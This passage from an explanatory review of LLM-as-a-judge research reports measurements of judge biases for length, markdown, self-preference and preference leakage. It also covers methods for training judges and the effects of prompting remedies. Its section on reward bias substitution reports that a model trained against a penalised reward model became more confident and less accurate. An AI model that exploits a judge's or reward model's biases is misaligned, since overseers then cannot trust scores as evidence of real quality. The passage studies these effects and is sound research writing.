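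Soumik tested padding directly, using 50 pairs that each matched a base answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expanded versions, with instructions to add detail but no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. In a similar test of formatting, Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The table gives both scores, with Norman's position figures for the same models.

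| Judge | Net position bias on MT-Bench | Preference for padded answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Soumik's main claims include a preference for concise answers in all five models, but the measurements don't clearly show this in any of them. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which may be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance, but they show a preference for longer answers.

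Tests with padded pairs can detect a preference for extra words that tests with natural pairs would miss. They can't prove that the preference is wrong, because a reader might find the added detail helpful, and Soumik didn't check these pairs with people. A second test compared 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so even Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't simply favour short answers.

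Formatting had the largest effect in four of the five judges, while Llama's preference for padding was slightly stronger. For formatting, Soumik did compare the judges with people. Two annotators judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of those pairs, and the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%. With so few pairs and annotators, the human figure could be off by more than ten points. It is therefore unclear whether the lowest of those four favors markdown more than people do, but the highest rates are well above the plausible range for people.

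A judge can have little of one bias and a lot of another. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest position bias of the 21 judges Norman tested and the strongest preference for markdown of the five Soumik tested. Passing a swap test for position bias therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores presentation.

The usual test for authority bias adds a fake reference to one of two answers and changes nothing else. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, along with others that added factual errors or attractive formatting. They found that people and LLM judges were both vulnerable, to different degrees. Neither Norman nor Soumik measured authority bias, so their results can't show whether it has declined.

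### Self-preference

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. If a judge picks its own answer over another model's in 70% of comparisons, and an answer key shows that its answer was better in 65%, only the extra 5 percentage points suggest bias.

Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human ones and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people did. The gap was about 25 points for Claude-v1, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The study had too little data to conclude that the judges were biased.

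Tasks with known answers make it easier to test whether a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that for strong models, much of it is. But when a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge still often preferred that answer to a correct one, which looks like favouritism.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for apparent self-preference. A judge that gets a question wrong may favour any answer with the same mistake, whichever model wrote it. To control for this, the paper compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. With this control, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant. Some judges do seem to favour their own answers, but earlier studies had counted many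 ordinary mistakes as bias.

Soumik's results also show that the design can easily mislead. The original test had 50 pairs, each with one answer from Gemini and one from Claude, and the judges didn't consistently prefer their own family. These pairs can't measure self-preference in GPT-4o or Llama, because neither answer comes from their families. Soumik later added 100 pairs that cover every judge's family. Even in those pairs, one model's answers may be more accurate or complete, so measuring self-preference still requires checking the quality of the answers.

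### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on its answers. To test this, *Preference Leakage* (2025), whose first author also led the survey, used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the student, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students in head-to-head comparisons.

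The leakage score is positive when each of two judges gives its own student a higher win rate than the other judge does. The score averaged about 24% for GPT-4o and Gemini and about 16% for Gemini and Llama, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

Both judges read the same answers, so differences in quality alone can't explain why they pick different winners. But the score doesn't show which judge is wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini may score different qualities highly, and each student has learned to produce the ones its teacher favours. The effect on a leaderboard is much the same as favouritism, because a developer who trains on GPT-4o's answers gains an advantage wherever GPT-4o is the judge, even if users wouldn't notice any improvement.

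### What might cause the biases

Li and colleagues describe the root causes of bias as an open question. The best-developed proposal is that judges favor familiar text. Perplexity measures this familiarity and is low when a language model assigns high probabilities to a text's words. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that most of the judges they could test gave low-perplexity texts higher ratings than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity, so self-preference could be a side effect of favoring familiar text.

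Familiarity could explain preference leakage in the same way, since student models imitate their teachers' style. It doesn't obviously explain why leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was near zero. The evidence for this explanation is also correlational, and predictable text may be clearer in ways that the human ratings miss. Familiarity can't explain position bias, because swapping the order of two texts changes neither text.

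A rival explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to better distinguish their own summaries from others, and the models' self-preference rose with their accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across models without that training, although the training may have changed other things too. Recognition does not explain leakage well, because the judges in *Preference Leakage* favoured their students' answers but could barely identify them.

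Length and formatting bias may come from people. Developers train models on human preferences, so if people slightly prefer formatted answers, a model will learn to prefer them too. In Soumik's figures, people chose markdown 57% of the time, while some judges chose it almost always. A weak human preference alone can produce such a strong one in a judge. Suppose two answers differ only in formatting and 57% of people prefer the formatted one. A judge trained to predict the typical person's choice does best by picking the formatted answer every time. If this explanation is right, judges will exaggerate other mild human preferences in the same way, which researchers could test by comparing people's and judges' choices on the same pairs of answers.

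## Experiments on improving judges by training and prompting

Developers can improve a judge by training its model further or by changing how they prompt it. Li and colleagues divide the training examples into human labels and synthetic feedback. People produce the labels by scoring or comparing answers, and one collection in the survey combines more than 5 million such judgments. Language models produce the synthetic feedback by writing judgments or deliberately bad answers. Synthetic feedback is much cheaper, but a judge that learns from another model may copy that model's mistakes.

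Three techniques turn such examples into a better judge:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a target text, in this case a good judgment.
- Preference learning shows the model a better and a worse judgment of the same answers, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lets the model write its own judgments. A program compares each final verdict with a known answer, and training makes the judgments that earned a reward more probable.

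### JudgeLM: copying GPT-4

To build JudgeLM, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions and took answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored two answers to each question and explained its scores, at a total cost of about $4,000. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model, on 100,000 of these judgments and kept the rest for testing.

They also trained on copies of the examples with the two answers and their scores swapped. In a trial with 3,500 examples, 79% of verdicts then stayed the same when the answers were swapped, up from 73% without the added copies. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by less than a point.

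The largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of the test pairs. It is unclear how much of that agreement came from training, because the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna without this training failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of the questions. Zhu and colleagues compare their best agreement, 90%, with the 82% that people reach with each other on MT-Bench, but this means little because JudgeLM was trained to imitate a single teacher model and the questions were different. JudgeLM's 75% agreement with human labels on PandaLM is better evidence, since GPT-4 had scored 66% there in an earlier test.

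### The Self-Taught Evaluator: worse answers on purpose

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without human labels. Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases. A model answers the question, then writes a related but different one, such as why the Moon sometimes turns red, and answers that too. The second answer may be accurate and fluent, but it is a poor reply to the original question, so the researchers already know which answer is better.

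They made such pairs for about 20,000 user requests and trained the judge in rounds:

1. A model writes 15 judgments of each pair, with reasoning.
2. The researchers keep one judgment that reached the right verdict, and drop the pair if there is none.
3. They fine-tune Llama 3 70B on the judgments they kept.
4. The new judge writes the judgments for the next round, which again starts from the original Llama.

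A better judge gets more of the hard pairs right, so these pairs can enter the training set in later rounds. Li and colleagues classify the method as preference learning, but it is supervised fine-tuning because the model never trains on the wrong judgments.

Over five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Llama trained in a similar way on a human-labelled dataset reached 85.6%. On MT-Bench, however, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

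### J1: rewarding the right verdict

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 were made with altered instructions, as above, and the other 5,000 each contain a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The judge reasons about each pair and gives a verdict. Only the verdict is scored, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

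The training algorithm compares several judgments of the same pair. If six out of eight reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.75. The six right judgments score 0.25 above the average, so they become more probable, and the two wrong ones score 0.75 below it, so they become less probable. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair.

The table compares J1 and the Self-Taught Evaluator with their starting models. The human votes come from MT-Bench for the Self-Taught Evaluator and from Chatbot Arena for J1.

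| Judge | Starting model | RewardBench | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Llama 3 70B | 75.4% → 88.3% | 77.8% → 78.9% |
| J1, small | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% → 85.7% | 56.4% → 60.3% |
| J1, large | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4% → 93.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |

Training helped much more on RewardBench's curated pairs than on human votes. Disagreement among voters limits how well any judge can match their votes, but the training data may also explain part of the gap. One answer in each training pair fails to address the question or is wrong, so the judge is never trained to choose between two good answers, as voters often have to do.

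On JudgeBench, where a verdict must be right in both orders of the answers, the large J1 rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with DPO, scored 56.6%. The gap was wider for the small models, with J1 at 42.0% and EvalPlanner at 30.2%. On RewardBench, however, the large EvalPlanner was slightly ahead. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have some advantage over DPO, mainly in small models.

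Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias by rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, a set of pairs with checkable answers, this cut the small J1's flip rate from 37% to 29%. They also trained a pointwise version on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. This version scores each answer separately, so it can't have position bias, but it gave both answers the same score on 9% of pairs. It ranked 54% of pairs correctly, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 44%.

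General models have since overtaken all three judges in accuracy. The best models of 2026 reach 96% on JudgeBench without special training as judges, though under a slightly easier scoring rule. A small trained judge still has practical advantages because it is cheap and keeps data private, and no company can change or withdraw it.

### Prompting strategies

Besides swapping, Li and colleagues describe five ways to get better or cheaper verdicts from an existing model. Rules and rubrics specify which qualities to assess and what each score means. Worked examples show the judge finished judgments. Both are meant to make the judge apply the developer's standard instead of its own, but the judge may also copy irrelevant features of the examples, such as their length.

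Several judges can vote, take separate roles or hold a discussion. Voting removes errors that the judges make independently, but not those they share. In Soumik's tests, four of five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose, so a panel of those five would usually prefer markdown too. In multi-turn questioning, the judge asks the candidate model follow-up questions, which can show whether the candidate understands an answer or has only memorised it.

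The fifth strategy is to make fewer comparisons. Ranking 16 candidates by comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons. Comparing each candidate with one fixed baseline answer takes 16, and a knockout tournament takes 15.

The baseline method only sorts candidates into those that beat the baseline, tie with it or lose to it. If ten candidates beat it, the verdicts don't show which of them is best. A baseline of medium quality splits the candidates most evenly, but the developer has to find one first.

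A knockout reliably identifies only the winner, because the second-best candidate may lose to the best one in the first round. It is also sensitive to mistakes: the best of 16 candidates has to win four times in a row, so a judge that is right 90% of the time picks it in only about 66% of tournaments (0.9⁴). When every pair is compared, the same candidate has 15 matches and can still come first despite a wrong verdict or two. Even a judge that never errs needs at least 45 comparisons to put 16 candidates in complete order, so a method that uses 15 or 16 leaves part of the ranking undetermined.

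### A test of remedies on 400 items

Soumik compared several remedies on the same 400 MT-Bench items. The rubric had five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, each scored from 1 to 5. The combined remedy used a single prompt containing the rubric and a request for step-by-step reasoning, run with the answers in both orders. The table shows agreement with human labels. It counts ties, which make up 24% of those labels, so the figures are lower than those that leave ties out.

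| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combined remedy added 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash, but produced no significant gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Flash with this remedy had the highest agreement and cost about a tenth of a cent per verdict.

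With 20 comparisons against the plain prompt, about one would look significant by chance, so Soumik corrected for multiple tests. The paper reports three significant results after correction in some places and two in others, probably because it uses two statistical tests. The gains from the combined remedy for Claude and Flash remain significant under both. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning is significant under only one, with p-values of 0.0009 and 0.004 against a cutoff of about 0.0028 for the third-smallest value.

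Claude's large gain is partly due to its low starting agreement with people. With the plain prompt, it rated 98 pairs as ties, almost exactly as many as people did, but the low agreement suggests that many of these were not the pairs people rated as ties. With step-by-step reasoning, it rated only 14 pairs as ties.

Results were quite different on 200 items from LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The combined remedy lowered Llama's score from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%, and swapping alone lowered the scores of all five judges. The scoring method explains at least some of this. LLMBar has no ties, so a tie is always wrong. If a judge contradicts itself on 20 of 100 pairs, it gets about 10 of those 20 right when it reads each pair once, but none under the swapping rule, which counts them as ties. Its score drops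 by 10 points although it is no worse at telling the answers apart. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered no judge's score on LLMBar and raised Claude's from 74% to 87%, so it is the safer default.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had no clear preference for padded answers (−0.04), but with the combined prompt it preferred them (+0.28). Claude's score moved from −0.12 to +0.14. A remedy can therefore raise a judge's agreement with people while also making it more open to padding.

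### When removing one bias strengthens another

The same problem can be worse in training. A reward model scores each answer, much like a pointwise judge, and developers train another model to produce answers that score highly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. An older reward model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

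Besides overcorrecting one bias, training against it can strengthen a different one, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

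Dropping hedges may increase the reward in two ways, because it shortens the answer and because reward models tend to mark hedges down. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work something out. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice results would have considered the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction succeeded or moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on the answers the trained model produces, so developers have to optimise against the corrected reward and then measure several biases in the output. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that the team surveyed reported enough to establish success. The finding matters most for judges used in training,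 because a judge that only evaluates finished models does not affect their answers unless developers start tuning models to raise its scores.

### Does more computation give better verdicts?

One of the survey's open problems is how to scale judgment at inference time. The two main ways are to have the judge reason for longer or to have it judge the same pair many times and take a vote.

Voting has brought small gains, of 0.4 to 1.5 points. With 32 votes per pair, the large J1 rose from 69.6% to 70.4% on PPE, which combines checkable answers with human votes, and the small J1 rose from 59.8% to 61.3%. The Self-Taught Evaluator reached 88.7% on RewardBench with 32 votes, compared with 88.3% for its best single verdict. Using 32 votes required 32 times as much computation, apart from savings on processing the prompt.

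If a judge were right 70% of the time and its errors were independent from one attempt to the next, a majority of 32 votes would be right about 99% of the time. J1 gained little from voting and stayed near 70%, so it must make mostly the same mistakes on every attempt, and more votes can't correct them.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. When Zhu and colleagues had a small JudgeLM write out its reasons before scoring, agreement with GPT-4 didn't improve (75.5% against 75.9%), although the judge favoured the first answer less. Judging 5,000 pairs on one graphics processor took 6 hours and 40 minutes with reasons and 24 minutes without.

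Reasoning learned for other purposes doesn't always carry over to judging. DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B on long chains of reasoning from its R1 model. The resulting model scored higher than the original Llama on PPE Correctness (71.1% against 65.7%) but lower on JudgeBench (46.0% against 48.6%). J1 started from the same Llama and scored 60.0% on JudgeBench, and the small J1 typically used only about 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict. How a judge has learned to use its reasoning seems to matter more than the length. J1's reasoning included writing its own reference answer and rechecking the candidates against it, which is useful when a question has a right answer.

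Li and colleagues list further costs. A judge may talk itself out of a correct verdict, and long reasoning gives attackers more to exploit.

### Examiners, agents and judges of judges

Dynamic judging is another open problem. An examiner model can write its own questions and adapt them to the candidate's earlier answers. This makes it harder for the candidate to succeed by memorising a public test, and it avoids questions that are far too easy or too hard.

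The difficulty is that two candidates then take different exams. Adaptive tests for people solve this by placing ability and difficulty on one scale. In the simplest model, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is the candidate's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Suppose model X gets 60% of hard questions right (d = 1.5) and model Y gets 80% of easier ones right (d = 0). Solving for θ gives about 1.9 for X and 1.4 for Y, so X is stronger despite its lower score. But test makers estimate d from many earlier answers to the same question, and a question that an examiner has just invented has none. The examiner would have to guess the difficulty, or try each question on other models first, which gives up some of the speed. Li and colleagues list adaptive difficulty as a direction for future work.

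Before giving a verdict, an agent judge can plan several steps, run code, open files or search for evidence, while an ordinary judge only reads the output. If a coding assistant reports that its program passes every test, for example, an agent judge can run the tests instead of only assessing whether the report is plausible. This takes more computation and adds steps at which something can go wrong.

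Some systems add a meta-judge, which evaluates the judgments of other judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews this work. In one system, several models score each judgment against a rubric. The system combines their scores by averaging, voting or discussion, and discards judgments that fall below a threshold. Precision, the share of accepted judgments that are correct, rose by more than 15% on JudgeBench.

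Precision can rise because the system gives fewer verdicts. If a judge is right on 60 of 100 pairs and the meta-judge keeps 50 judgments, 38 of them right, precision goes from 60% to 76%. But the meta-judge has also discarded 22 correct judgments and left half the pairs without a verdict. This is acceptable for selecting training data, where a developer can do without some examples, but it is a poor fit when every answer needs a mark.

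Another method, Meta-Rewarding, has one model write answers, judge them and then judge its own judgments, and trains it on the results. Silva and colleagues report that the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But AlpacaEval also uses an LLM judge, so some of the rise may come from answers that fit that judge's biases. A separate study in their review directly compared the biases of meta-judges and single judges and found them about equally biased, though meta-judges showed modestly less position bias.
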